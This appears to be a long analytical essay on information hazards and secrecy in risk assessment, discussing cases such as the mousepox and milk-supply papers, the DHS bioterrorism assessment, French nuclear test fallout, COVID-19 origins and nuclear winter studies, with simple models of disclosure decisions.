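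*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) uses the term "Goldilocks zone" for the people who gain most from a publication, those who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. For much of what a global risk panel would discuss, the major military powers could probably discover the knowledge themselves, and a lone amateur probably could not apply it. The readers to worry about would be weaker states and well-funded groups with some trained scientists.

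### The mousepox paper

In 2001 Australian researchers, including Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, reported that they had added a gene to the mousepox virus while trying to make an infectious contraceptive to control mice. The altered virus instead killed the mice, including many vaccinated ones. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and biosecurity specialists feared that a similar change would let smallpox overcome its vaccine.

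The researchers and the journal's editors understood this before publication. According to Boyd, they went ahead because the crucial elements had already appeared elsewhere, and because they thought one more article would make no difference when so much dangerous information was available. Lewis and colleagues report that the Australian government was thinking about accidents, in which another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. A committee of the US National Academies later judged the publication appropriate.

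Another group at the same institution thought the team could have predicted the result and so should not have attempted the work. If that group was right, a skilled attacker could have predicted the result too, and the paper's main effect was to draw attention to it. Ramshaw came to think the research "should never have started in the first place".

Some experts credit the paper with showing that a vaccine alone would not be enough against smallpox, and with prompting work on drugs. American regulators approved the first smallpox drug in 2018, though the anthrax letters of 2001 had also given governments reasons to want one. Lewis and colleagues consider the finding a large part of what an attacker would need to know, and the worst case a threat to civilisation. They conclude that "raising the alarm" may have to meet a higher standard to justify publishing such work.

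### The milk-supply paper

Unlike the mousepox team, which found its result by accident, Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University set out to study an attack. In 2005 they used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if terrorists put a toxin into the US milk supply, and found that thousands of people could be poisoned. Because they traced a known poison through a known industry, their paper is closer than the mousepox paper to what a risk panel would write.

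Wein and Liu presented the work to government and industry officials months before publication. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it on 25 May but delayed to hear the health department's concerns, then published it at the end of June without substantive changes, according to BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online*. An official at the department had called the paper "a road map for terrorists". The department's spokesman, Marc Wolfson, was describing an attention hazard when he told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that harm might come from the information "being packaged the way it was".

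Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote an editorial explaining the decision to publish. He said that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about the amount of toxin needed, and that anything else important in it was already on the web. Fox News' *Report Terrorists May Target Milk Supply* adds another reason for publishing, that the analysis could help biodefence. Wein hoped it would educate policymakers, and also the public, who could then put pressure on them.

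Boyd calls the argument that the facts are already on the web spurious, because conceiving an attack is an important part of any plot and scattered facts can become sensitive once someone combines them. Boyd is right about this, since a search engine finds a fact for someone who already knows to look for it. But Alberts's case did not depend entirely on publication being harmless, and a model that shows where protection would save the most lives is useful to the people who have to pay for that protection.

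The dairy industry thought the paper was both dangerous and wrong. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association wrote that the Food and Drug Administration had raised the same scenario with the industry in 2002, and that companies had quietly tightened security since. He added that ordinary processing would neutralise nearly all the toxin. Wein had relied on tests of other foods, and the industry faulted Wein for overlooking studies on milk that Detlefsen conceded were not public.

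Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher writing in the same volume, complained that people had argued far more about whether the paper was dangerous than about whether it was correct. Leitenberg found no good evidence that any terrorist group had ever produced the toxin. Many authors said the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had done so, but it had apparently never obtained the organism. Wein and Liu had described a vulnerability, but their model could not determine how likely anyone was to exploit it.

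### A test for disclosure

Publishing can raise the number of attacks and also reduce the damage they do. The formula for risk as threat, vulnerability and consequence can put both effects into one sum:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance of success × loss per success

The panel works this out for each way it could handle the information and chooses the option with the lowest figure. The numbers below are invented, and a loss of 1 means the loss from one successful attack under present defences.

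| Choice | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0020 |
| Publish, and new defences halve the loss | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1/2 | 0.0018 |
| Publish, and new defences cut the loss by a third | 0.12 | 0.03 | 2/3 | 0.0024 |
| Tell only the defenders, who halve the loss | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1/2 | 0.0010 |

In this example, publication leads to one extra attempt every fifty years and one more success in every hundred attempts. Together, these small increases raise the expected loss by 80 per cent, so publishing is better than withholding only if defences cut the damage by more than 44 per cent.

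The time needed to build defences also matters. If the defences that halve the loss take two years to build, publishing adds 0.0016 to the expected loss in each of those years, or 0.0032 in all. After that, it lowers the expected loss by only 0.0002 a year, so it takes another sixteen years to offset the increase. This is a strong reason to warn defenders before publishing. Boyd notes approvingly that ABC News did so in 2005. After finding lax security at research reactors on 25 university campuses, it told the universities and the government six weeks before the broadcast.

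On these figures, a private warning is the best choice if the defenders act on it, but they may not. A company that would bear only part of the cost of an attack has a reason to spend too little on preventing one. Shapiro and Siegel describe how American regulators did not require nuclear power plants to be able to repel attacks with some weapons identified as threats in intelligence assessments, because the industry thought defending against them was too expensive. Electricity companies took stockpiling spare transformers seriously only after many articles had exposed the shortage. But publicity doesn't always work either. Boyd notes that congressional investigators exposed weak licensing of radioactive materials in 2003 and found the same weaknesses four years later.

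The attackers might also discover the route without help. If there is an even chance that they soon will, the expected loss from not publishing is 0.0028, halfway between 0.0020 and 0.0036. Publishing then has a lower expected loss even if defences cut the damage by only a third. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to base the decision on this calculation, but it shows what someone has to believe to favour publishing or suppression.

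Shapiro and Siegel are more optimistic about openness. In their formal model, a government and a terrorist group both search for weak points among a finite set of targets, and any general information the government releases speeds up both searches. The terrorists may find a better target if they keep looking, but meanwhile the government is fixing the weaknesses it finds. Releasing information tends to be worthwhile when the government, helped by outside experts, searches faster than the terrorists. Wein and Manas Baveja provided an example when they used public data on fingerprint readers to find a flaw in the checks at US borders, along with a remedy that would work even against terrorists who knew about it.

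When the government already knows of a weak point, releasing that information makes terrorists more likely to learn of it too. But it also usually makes an attack there less likely to succeed, whereas the invented example assumed the opposite. Shapiro and Siegel therefore favour release when terrorists probably know already and defenders can do a lot with the information. They add that protecting one site may send attackers to another that matters more, which a simple calculation leaves out.

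Their conclusions depend on weaknesses being fixable and attackers being poor analysts. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing about whether scientists should publish AI research, compare fields where weaknesses can be fixed with fields where they can't. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user automatically. Some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, so learning more about how to make a dangerous virus may not lead to protection. The balance is worse still for nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Publication barely changes the loss from each successful attack, so it fails the test on almost any numbers.

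Shevlane and Dafoe count only effects on security. Publication also helps science advance and lets outsiders hold laboratories to account, so a paper that narrowly fails their test may still be worth publishing. A panel has another reason to publish, because readers cannot check reasoning it withholds.

### How much a reader can do with a text

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, object that security reviewers greatly overrate what people can do with a published method. They wrote about the H5N1 bird flu papers, but their argument applies generally. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which an article can hardly convey. In 2010 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterial cell controlled by a synthetic genome. Attempts to transplant the genome had failed for two years, but the article mentioned the difficulty in only two sentences. One researcher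 sat beside the team's specialist, used the same materials and tried to copy every movement, but got 20 successful colonies compared with the specialist's 2,000.

Weapons makers have had similar trouble. Soviet scientists at three institutes took 20 years to develop one antibiotic-resistant strain of a bacterium. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also cite the drug company Amgen, which could not reproduce 89 per cent of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. This is weaker evidence, because some of those findings may have been false.

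The need for tacit knowledge is a good reason to expect that publishing a method will raise an attacker's chance of success only slightly. It matters less for attention hazards, because a team that already has the skills benefits from learning where to apply them, and a state may be willing to spend 20 years acquiring them. It also doesn't stop unskilled people from trying.

Others defend publication on the ground that attackers already know, which is only sometimes true. The journalist Andy Bowers, who had described a loophole in airport security, wrote that "any terrorist worth his AK-47 realized it a long time ago". But Boyd quotes a captured 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, admitted that the group noticed biological and chemical weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them". In an older example from Lewis and colleagues, governments publicly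 renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and Japan concluded that Western powers thought the weapons useful and started a programme. In both cases the hazard came from general statements by governments, not from a detailed pathway.

Suppression can also draw attention. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist, thought that the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* would have gone unnoticed if the Department of Energy had answered "no comment" instead of going to court. In 2010 the Pentagon bought and destroyed 9,500 copies of an intelligence officer's memoir. Advance copies had already gone out, so readers could find the secrets by comparing them with the censored edition. The book became a bestseller. More than 500 newspapers covered the milk paper after its month's delay.

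These are reasons to decide early and quietly, but they don't show that a panel should publish everything it finds. A panel run like the IPCC later posts its drafts and review comments, so a passage that the authors cut from the second draft would be easy to find in the first, with a reviewer's note explaining why it was dangerous.

### When any one person can publish

Even if most people who know about a pathway judge it too dangerous to publish, one of them may disagree and publish it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this leads to too much publication even when everyone has good intentions. Some people overestimate the value of publishing and others underestimate it, and the person with the highest estimate determines whether the pathway is published.

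In their model, *N* people each see the true value *V* plus an independent random error, and each publishes if the result is positive. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one person publishes is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose that publishing is harmful, with *V* = −1, and that the errors in people's estimates of *V* follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone then publishes by mistake about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes rises to about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. The effect is probably weaker among real experts, because they share training and read the same papers, so their errors are not fully independent.

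Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence and discuss it, or defer to the judgement of others. When discussion is impossible, each can require a larger expected benefit before acting. Under one set of assumptions, one of four people in this position should publish only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation of the error in that estimate. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly suggest that scientists who reason that a rival will soon publish anyway should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

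A panel that decides collectively avoids part of the unilateralist's curse, but each reviewer who receives a draft could release it. The curse also works in reverse when any member can block a decision, as a government can when the IPCC approves a summary, because the member with the most pessimistic estimate then determines the outcome.

### The evidence that attackers use publications

States have learned from published work. The US government released the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the Manhattan Project, in August 1945. Boyd cites the historian Michael Gordin, who considers the report perhaps the most important single source of American information for the Soviet bomb project. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies.

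The evidence on terrorists is limited to scattered cases. Shapiro and Siegel repeat a report that an Aum Shinrikyo chemist worked out how to make the nerve agent VX only after finding a missing formula in a chemistry magazine. If the report is accurate, this is a clear example of a publication supplying information an attacker lacked. The cult killed a man with VX in 1994. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate cited an American government report on cargo inspection in its account of an attempt to blow up two aircraft. The citation shows that someone in the group knew of the report, but not that the plot depended on it.

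Boyd, who wants people to publish less, concedes that since September 2001 writers have identified weaknesses in countless targets and terrorists have not exploited them. Two snipers terrorised the Washington area in 2002 with a method that anyone could have copied, but eight years later nobody had done so. Bostrom calls the danger of such an example a template hazard. The historical record of attacks is also unreliable. Leitenberg checked a respected research centre's list of 18 biological and chemical attacks on crops and livestock between 1915 and 2000, and found that 11 or 12 were false allegations, bluffs or otherwise not what the list claimed.

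There is no public record of anyone attempting the attack that Wein and Liu modelled, but this is very weak evidence that Alberts was right, because successful attacks of this kind would be very rare whether or not anyone published. On the invented figures in the table, the chance of twenty years without a success is about 96 per cent if the panel says nothing and 93 per cent if it publishes.

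## What secrecy does to the accuracy of a risk assessment

Withholding evidence can introduce errors into a risk assessment and stop people from finding errors that would have happened anyway. Some errors are random and scatter separate estimates above and below the truth. Others come from a bias that pushes every estimate the same way. Consulting more experts reduces random error but does not remove a bias they share.

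If *n* teams make independent estimates with a standard deviation σ and a shared bias *b*, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is

√(b² + σ²/n)

Suppose that each team's independent error has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 and that all the teams share a bias *b* of 0.5. One team will typically be wrong by 0.71 and the average of ten teams by 0.52, and adding more teams cannot bring the typical error below 0.5. Secrecy makes a shared bias more likely because everyone depends on the figures that one office releases. The office can bias those figures without falsifying anything. For example, if it has two equally good measurements of the same quantity and always releases the lower one, its figures will on average be 0.56 standard deviations too low.

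### A bioterrorism assessment with a missing number

In 2004 a presidential directive told the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. DHS hired a contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, and finished the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment in 2006. It classified the report as secret but asked the National Research Council (2008), which carried out studies for the US National Academies, to review the method independently. The council's 13-member committee included Louis Anthony Cox, a critic of calculating risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence.

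*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a technical chapter by the National Academies committee, explains the method. Battelle's analysts built an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of an attack, for each of 28 germs and toxins. Each tree had 17 steps, including the choice of target, the production of the agent and the chance that the authorities intervene. Experts, most of them from Battelle, estimated the probability of each branch. To find the risk from one route through the tree, the analysts multiplied the probabilities along it by the expected deaths. A typical route had a probability of about one in ten billion and could kill tens of thousands of people. The analysts then added up the risks from each agent's routes and ranked the agents.

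DHS reported only relative risks. If *p* is the probability that terrorists use an agent and *c* is the expected number of deaths if they do, the reported figure for agent *i* was

rᵢ = pᵢcᵢ / Σ pⱼcⱼ

DHS did not give the sum in the denominator of this fraction, even in the classified report, so the committee could not recover the expected deaths or check any of the results. The committee noted that if new detectors and better quarantine cut deaths from every agent to a third, the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same proportion and none of the reported figures would change. Leaving out the sum protected no secret, because DHS would have classified the results either way. The committee guessed that someone had wanted to make the figures look less stark.

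The committee also found a mistake in how the assessment counted repeated attacks. If a group has succeeded once and has a chance λ of getting away with each further attack, the expected number of successful attacks is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25. After the committee objected, Battelle offered a new formula, which gave 91. The committee chose 0.9 only as an illustration, so the example does not show how wrong the published ranking was. The two errors were in opposite directions, which suggests poor checking rather than bias.

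The treatment of terrorists' decisions was more controversial. The experts fixed the probabilities of those decisions in advance, so terrorists in the model would have been no more likely to choose an agent if it turned out to be far deadlier than expected. Five committee members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) argued in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the same method would have rated the attacks of September 2001 an insignificant risk. DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It added that the committee's preferred models assumed that terrorists always knew which choices would do the most harm, which even the US government could not always predict.

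DHS admitted to one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results. It also said a simpler analysis had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its ranking. Outsiders cannot check either statement without the classified results.

The National Research Council committee became much more critical of the DHS assessment after studying it in full. Its interim report, issued in November 2006, called the method "adequate but incomplete". It later advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults. DHS objected that it had sent the full assessment to two members and the Academies' headquarters the month before the interim report came out. Both accounts can be true if the other eleven members had not read it by the time of that report. In January 2008 DHS received the draft critique for a security review, and used the review to dispute the findings.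 The critique appeared that September, after the committee had reworded a few statements.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that only Battelle could run the department's bioterrorism risk model. The reviewers did not know how anyone could validate it, and were unsure whether DHS's leaders had fully understood its assumptions. They rated the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes as near the state of the art. Anyone can obtain the software for these models, and analysts compare their predictions with real disasters. Openness is only part of the reason for the difference, since biological attacks are much rarer than floods. With so few attacks to test a model against, outside scrutiny of its reasoning matters more.

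### Fallout in French Polynesia

France exploded 41 nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974. Under a 2010 law, people who were there and later developed certain cancers can claim compensation. The state can now refuse a claim if the person received less than 1 millisievert of radiation in a year, a little under half the average person's yearly dose from natural sources. The state also held the measurements needed to work out a claimant's dose.

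The compensation committee relies on doses that the military division of France's Atomic Energy Commission calculated in 2005 and 2006. The defence ministry published the results without the original records or the details of the calculations. In 2009 the government asked the International Atomic Energy Agency to arrange an expert review. The reviewers did not have the original records and assumed that all the data and calculations were correct. They concluded that the real doses might have been even lower than calculated. The compensation committee later described the official results as "validated" by international experts.

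In 2013 France declassified hundreds of documents about its atmospheric nuclear tests. *Radiation Exposures and Compensation of Victims of French Atmospheric Nuclear Tests* (Philippe, Schoenberger and Ahmed, 2021) uses these files to give several reasons why the official dose estimates were too low. In July 1974 the test called Centaure sent a radioactive cloud over Tahiti. The official study counted only the fallout that a monitoring station measured on 19 July, which was 2.5 million becquerels per square metre instead of the full 3.4 million. (One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) The original map put the fallout around Papeete, the capital, at up to 0.3 times the station's level. Later official copies of the map showed 0.2, and the dose calculation used 0.13. Together these errors made the estimated doses from contaminated ground and air about three times too low.

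The official estimate of the maximum radiation dose in the Gambier islands from the 1966 Aldebaran test assumed that people drank from the main village's stream. Isolated households typically drank rainwater from their roofs, which was about 20 times as contaminated.

| Test and place | Who | Official dose (mSv) | Revised dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldebaran, Gambier islands (maximum) | Children aged 1–2 | 9.4 | 24.6 |
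| Aldebaran, Gambier islands (maximum) | Adults | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Centaure, Papeete area | Children aged 1–2 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Centaure, Papeete area | Adults | 0.45 | 0.94 |

On the official figures, about 11,000 people received more than 1 mSv in a year. Philippe and colleagues estimate up to 110,000, about 90 per cent of the population. The number grew much more than the doses did because some 80,000 people lived around Papeete, where the official adult dose was below 1 mSv. The higher number is uncertain because the revised adult dose there is still slightly below 1 mSv, with only the top of its range (1.10 mSv) above it, and because the team had no measurements of contaminated food on several other islands. But France's highest administrative court has indicated that doubt should favour the claimant, so it matters legally that the state cannot rule out a higher dose.

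Philippe and colleagues found that the official maximum could be too low for all six tests they examined. The chance of this would be 1 in 64 if each error were equally likely to go either way, but this is not a fair test for bias, because they were looking for omissions that would raise the maximum and accepted some of the official food figures unchecked. They also found a possible motive in the files, where officials who surveyed the Gambier islands in 1966 suggested that it might be necessary to minimise the true doses to keep the inhabitants' trust, though this does not show that the analysts of 2006 did the same.

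In July 2021 President Emmanuel Macron promised in Tahiti to open the remaining archives, except for material that could help someone build a weapon. A French parliamentary inquiry recommended in June 2025 that the state abandon the 1 mSv threshold.

### A toxin with a withheld sequence

Scientists can also prolong a mistake by withholding information on their own initiative. In 2013 Californian researchers reported finding a new type of botulinum toxin in a baby with botulism. Biologists sort botulinum toxins, the most poisonous substances known, into seven types, A to G, according to which antitoxin neutralises them. No existing antitoxin seemed to work on the new toxin, so the researchers called it type H. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin yet existed. Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also severely limited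 the number of laboratories that could develop one.

When the researchers shared the bacterium with other laboratories, a team including Susan Maslanka of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that existing antitoxins did work. The toxin turned out to be a hybrid of types F and A. *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA* (Pellett, Tepp and colleagues, February 2016) calls it "FA" to reflect this.

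The original alarm was exaggerated but had some basis. According to *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, existing antitoxins neutralise this toxin 20 to more than 500 times less efficiently than they do the standard types. *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reports that the first team failed to neutralise it with a research antitoxin, even at a ratio of 595:1 to the toxin, but later researchers succeeded with a mixture of antitoxins at ratios from 20:1 to 200:1. The bacterium also makes a type B toxin, so in tests on an unpurified sample the antitoxin had to neutralise both toxins.

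The first team's mistake came from its laboratory tests, not from secrecy. Withholding the sequence made it harder for others to notice the resemblance to known toxins. But the scientists who corrected the claim needed access to the bacterium, which its discoverers could share with qualified laboratories without publishing the sequence.

### The missing evidence on COVID-19

When the World Health Organization (WHO) investigated how the COVID-19 pandemic began, it never received much of the evidence. In 2021 it appointed 27 experts to the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) to compare two main hypotheses, that the virus spread to people from animals or that it escaped in a laboratory accident. According to MLO's *WHO takes action to better understand COVID-19* (2025), WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the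 animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories, but China did not provide them.

SAGO published its conclusions in June 2025 in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reported that the group found most of the available evidence supported an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident. One member had resigned and three others had asked for their names to be removed, according to Global News. A critic quoted by IPS (2025) complained that the report added almost nothing to what a few independent investigators had already found. In a later *Nature* article, 23 of the original members again judged that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favoured an animal origin. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins* reproduces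 part of that article.

Nobody has shown that SAGO's conclusion is wrong, so there is no error to measure. The missing evidence kept the group from narrowing the possibilities. Even a small release could have helped. In early 2023 Chinese scientists briefly uploaded genetic data from swabs taken at a Wuhan market three years earlier. Foreign researchers who downloaded the data found genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in swabs that had tested positive for it. This was good evidence that the animals had been at the market, though it did not prove they were infected.

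China's refusal to release laboratory records is weak evidence of an accident if the government would probably have refused anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal origin starts out three times as likely as an accident, and that the government would withhold the records with a probability of 0.95 after an accident and 0.80 otherwise. The refusal then lowers the odds of an animal origin from 3 to 1 to about 2.5 to 1. A government might refuse even without an accident because it is habitually secretive, or because it wants to hide an outbreak that began in a badly regulated animal trade.

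WHO's director-general also asked other governments that had investigated the origin to share what they knew. In January 2025 the CIA announced its low-confidence assessment that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, but published no evidence. *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS‑CoV‑2*, a summary by the public health network EMPHNET, lists "available intelligence statements and reports" among SAGO's sources. A statement like the CIA's is hard to use because a panel cannot tell whether the agency has new evidence or has read the same papers differently.

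### The fires that nuclear planners left out

Some mistakes in secret work have causes other than secrecy. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden asked why American nuclear planners had for decades counted blast damage but not fire damage. A large nuclear explosion over a city would start many fires at once, which could merge into a single mass fire. Eden estimated that a 300-kiloton bomb over the Pentagon would burn 40 to 65 square miles. For weapons of that size, fire would usually destroy a larger area than blast.

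Nobody had hidden the danger of fire from the planners. Fire had burned much of Hiroshima, and the government's public handbook on nuclear weapons discussed it. Eden blames organisational habits for the planners' neglect of fire. Before and during the Second World War, the US Air Force's predecessor concentrated on destroying particular targets with explosives. It recruited engineers who understood blast, and planners later used that expertise to produce standard tables for nuclear weapons. Fire research received much less money, and planners dismissed fire as too unpredictable. In the 1980s the physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues developed a way to predict fire damage. The government nearly adopted it, but dropped the work in the early 1990s.

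Secrecy probably prolonged the omission of fire damage, because the government classified the planners' methods and few outsiders could see what they left out. But people with full access knew about the omission and still did not correct it, so secrecy cannot be the main explanation. Leaving out fire made more sense for a war planner than it would for a risk panel. A commander who has to be sure of destroying a target may want to count only the most predictable damage, but a panel that estimated deaths this way would get a figure that was too low. The omission also suited the military, since planners who expect less damage from each bomb will ask for more bombs, though Eden does not think that anyone left out fire for that reason.

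### When secret access helps

People with access to secrets can correct mistakes that the public cannot. In the late 1950s many American politicians and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Intelligence agencies had encouraged this belief by forecasting more than a hundred Soviet launchers by 1961. In September 1961, after studying photographs from secret satellites, they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. The real number was four. The public learned that there was no "missile gap" only because officials chose to reveal the conclusion.

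Before the photographs arrived, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. They had much the same intelligence, so each service's interests probably influenced how it filled the gaps in that intelligence. A panel that must rely on people with access to secrets would therefore do better to consult several bodies with competing interests than to trust one.

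Confidentiality can also make people more candid. The National Research Council kept reviewers' comments on its bioterrorism critique confidential to protect its deliberations. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes identifying details before publishing the reports, which protects the pilots and still lets others learn about the hazard.

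French officials were also more candid in secret. In 1966 they estimated the adult dose in the Gambier islands after the Aldebaran test at 7.1 mSv, higher than the maximum the government's analysts calculated in 2006. The islanders could not use that estimate to support a claim until France declassified the files, 47 years after the test.

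## Judging the effects of nuclear war from public evidence

Very few people know which targets a nuclear-armed state would attack, or with how many warheads. Scientists who study the consequences of nuclear war therefore publish a declared scenario, an open assumption about the number, power and location of the explosions, and use ordinary science to work out what would follow. No government has to confirm the scenario, and critics who find it unrealistic can change it and repeat the calculation. The results apply only to a war like the one in the scenario.

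In the 1980s, declared scenarios became central to the study of nuclear war's effects. By then, a UN committee had spent a quarter of a century studying real nuclear explosions, using the measurements governments chose to share.

### Fallout data from rival governments

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll dropped fallout on Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The next month, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. The tests continued, but in 1955 the General Assembly established the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) to assess how much radiation people receive and what it does to them. The committee included scientists from fifteen nations, among them the three that then had nuclear weapons, and published its first report in 1958.

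The UN committee had no monitoring stations of its own, so governments sent it measurements of radioactivity in air, rain and soil, and of strontium-90, which the body takes up like calcium, in milk and human bone. The committee compared the figures and used them to estimate doses. Its collection soon became the best available guide to what each country was measuring. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Survey of Fallout Operations* (1962) drew largely on the reports that other countries sent to the UN.

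Governments withheld facts about the weapons. American agencies classified a 1956 study of fallout from that year's Pacific tests and a 1957 study of how much of the radioactivity had come down nearby, both as Secret Restricted Data. The committee could have used the figure for nearby fallout, because radioactive material that fell near the test site could not spread around the world. It also had to guess the power of many explosions. As late as 1993 it put the total for all atmospheric tests at 545 megatons. It cut the total to 440 megatons in 2000, after the United States and Russia had published lists of their tests, so the old figure had been about a quarter too high. The mistake had little effect on the dose estimates, because the committee based them mainly on radioactive material found on the ground.

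Fallout also crosses borders, so a government's report of implausibly little strontium in its soil would have looked suspicious next to its neighbours' figures. The islanders of French Polynesia could not rely on this kind of check, because one state held nearly all the local measurements.

Historian Néstor Herran's *From unscare to UNSCEAR* (2013) is unflattering about the committee's origins. The superpowers had built the monitoring networks in the late 1940s for military surveillance, because debris in the air can reveal that a rival has tested a bomb and give clues to how it worked. Governments therefore had intelligence reasons both to support the networks and to limit what they published. Herran argues that the committee was also shaped by disputes over disarmament and a wish to play down the project. Other historians suspect that some governments hoped a long study would delay a test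 ban.

Despite these motives, the committee warned in 1958 that even small doses of radiation might cause genetic damage, and it listed an end to contamination from weapons tests among the steps that would benefit human health. Most members declined to join the Soviet Union in calling outright for a ban. Even a committee with dubious origins could reach an unwelcome conclusion when its evidence came from many countries that distrusted one another.

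### The scenarios of the 1980s

UNSCEAR could measure fallout from past nuclear explosions, but there has been no large nuclear war whose smoke could be measured. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued that fires in such a war would put enough smoke into the air to block sunlight across much of the world. The following year five American scientists, including Carl Sagan and Brian Toon, modelled the resulting cooling, which they called nuclear winter. They had no access to war plans, so they calculated the effects of assumed wars of very different sizes. In their model, a 100-megaton attack on cities cooled the land almost as severely as a general war with fifty times the explosive power, because cities contain so much flammable material. The cooling therefore depended more on the choice of targets than on total explosive power. Outsiders could estimate the explosive power,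 but states keep their targets secret.

In 1985, a committee of the US National Research Council studied a single baseline war in which the superpowers used about half the world's arsenals, or 6,500 megatons. It estimated that the fires would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, but thought that anything from 20 to 650 million was plausible. This range was 32-fold even though the committee had fixed the size of the war. The range came largely from ignorance about how cities burn, so a leaked war plan would not have narrowed it much.

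The largest international effort was SCOPE-ENUWAR, a study of the environmental consequences of nuclear war (ENUWAR) by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body of the world federation of scientific unions. About 300 scientists from more than 30 countries, including the Soviet Union, produced two volumes in the mid-1980s. The first dealt with smoke and climate, and the second with ecosystems and farming. Because climate modellers had not yet agreed on how much temperatures would fall, the second volume examined how a range of possible coolings would affect crops. Rice, for example, may produce no grain after a short cold spell at the wrong stage of growth, even if the yearly average temperature hardly changes. The volume concluded that starvation would probably kill more people than blast, burns and radiation together.

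A panel without classified information benefits from working backwards from the crop, first estimating how much cold a harvest can withstand. That estimate doesn't depend on which cities burn, and a later team with a better climate forecast can use it unchanged.

Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large studies of the 1980s moderated the most extreme forecasts of freezing but supported the view that a superpower war would be a climatic catastrophe. A UN study published in 1988 also found an extreme danger to all countries, however far from the explosions. The physicist Edward Teller of the Livermore weapons laboratory did not directly dispute the cooling but argued that there were too many uncertainties to know what would happen.

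### What the National Academies did in 2025

The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, which Congress ordered in its defence law for the 2021 budget year, appeared in June 2025 after a delay that critics had complained about. The committee first used classified information to evaluate computer models of the "source terms", the particles that nuclear explosions and their fires would send into the air. It then wrote an unclassified review of the whole chain from detonation to social collapse. Outsiders can check the review against the published literature, but they have to trust the committee on anything it learned from the classified information.

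The committee divided the chain into six stages. Secrecy is the main obstacle at only one of them.

| Stage | What limits the estimate | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons | Number of detonations, targets, height of bursts | Secret plans, and decisions nobody has yet made |
| Fires | How much fuel cities hold, how rubble burns, how fire spreads | Missing science |
| Smoke | How high it rises, what it consists of, how fast rain removes it | Missing science |
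| Climate and oceans | Clouds in very thick smoke; an ocean forecast that relies on one model | Missing science |
| Ecosystems | Many studies of slow warming, few of sudden cooling | Missing science |
| Society and economy | Panic, trade, government, recovery | Human behaviour that is hard to predict |

For the use of weapons, the committee offered four scenarios:

- a large exchange between major nuclear powers, with 2,000 warheads;
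- a moderate strategic exchange, with 400 warheads;
- a war between regional nuclear powers, with 150 warheads;
- a single detonation.

The committee based its war scenarios on public estimates of stockpiles and on general features of current military doctrine. It also assumed, as American studies had in 1975 and 1985, that a country would use only half its stockpile and keep the rest in case it had to face another adversary. If countries used their full stockpiles, the number of detonations would double. The committee warned that the true number in any of these wars could be considerably lower or higher.

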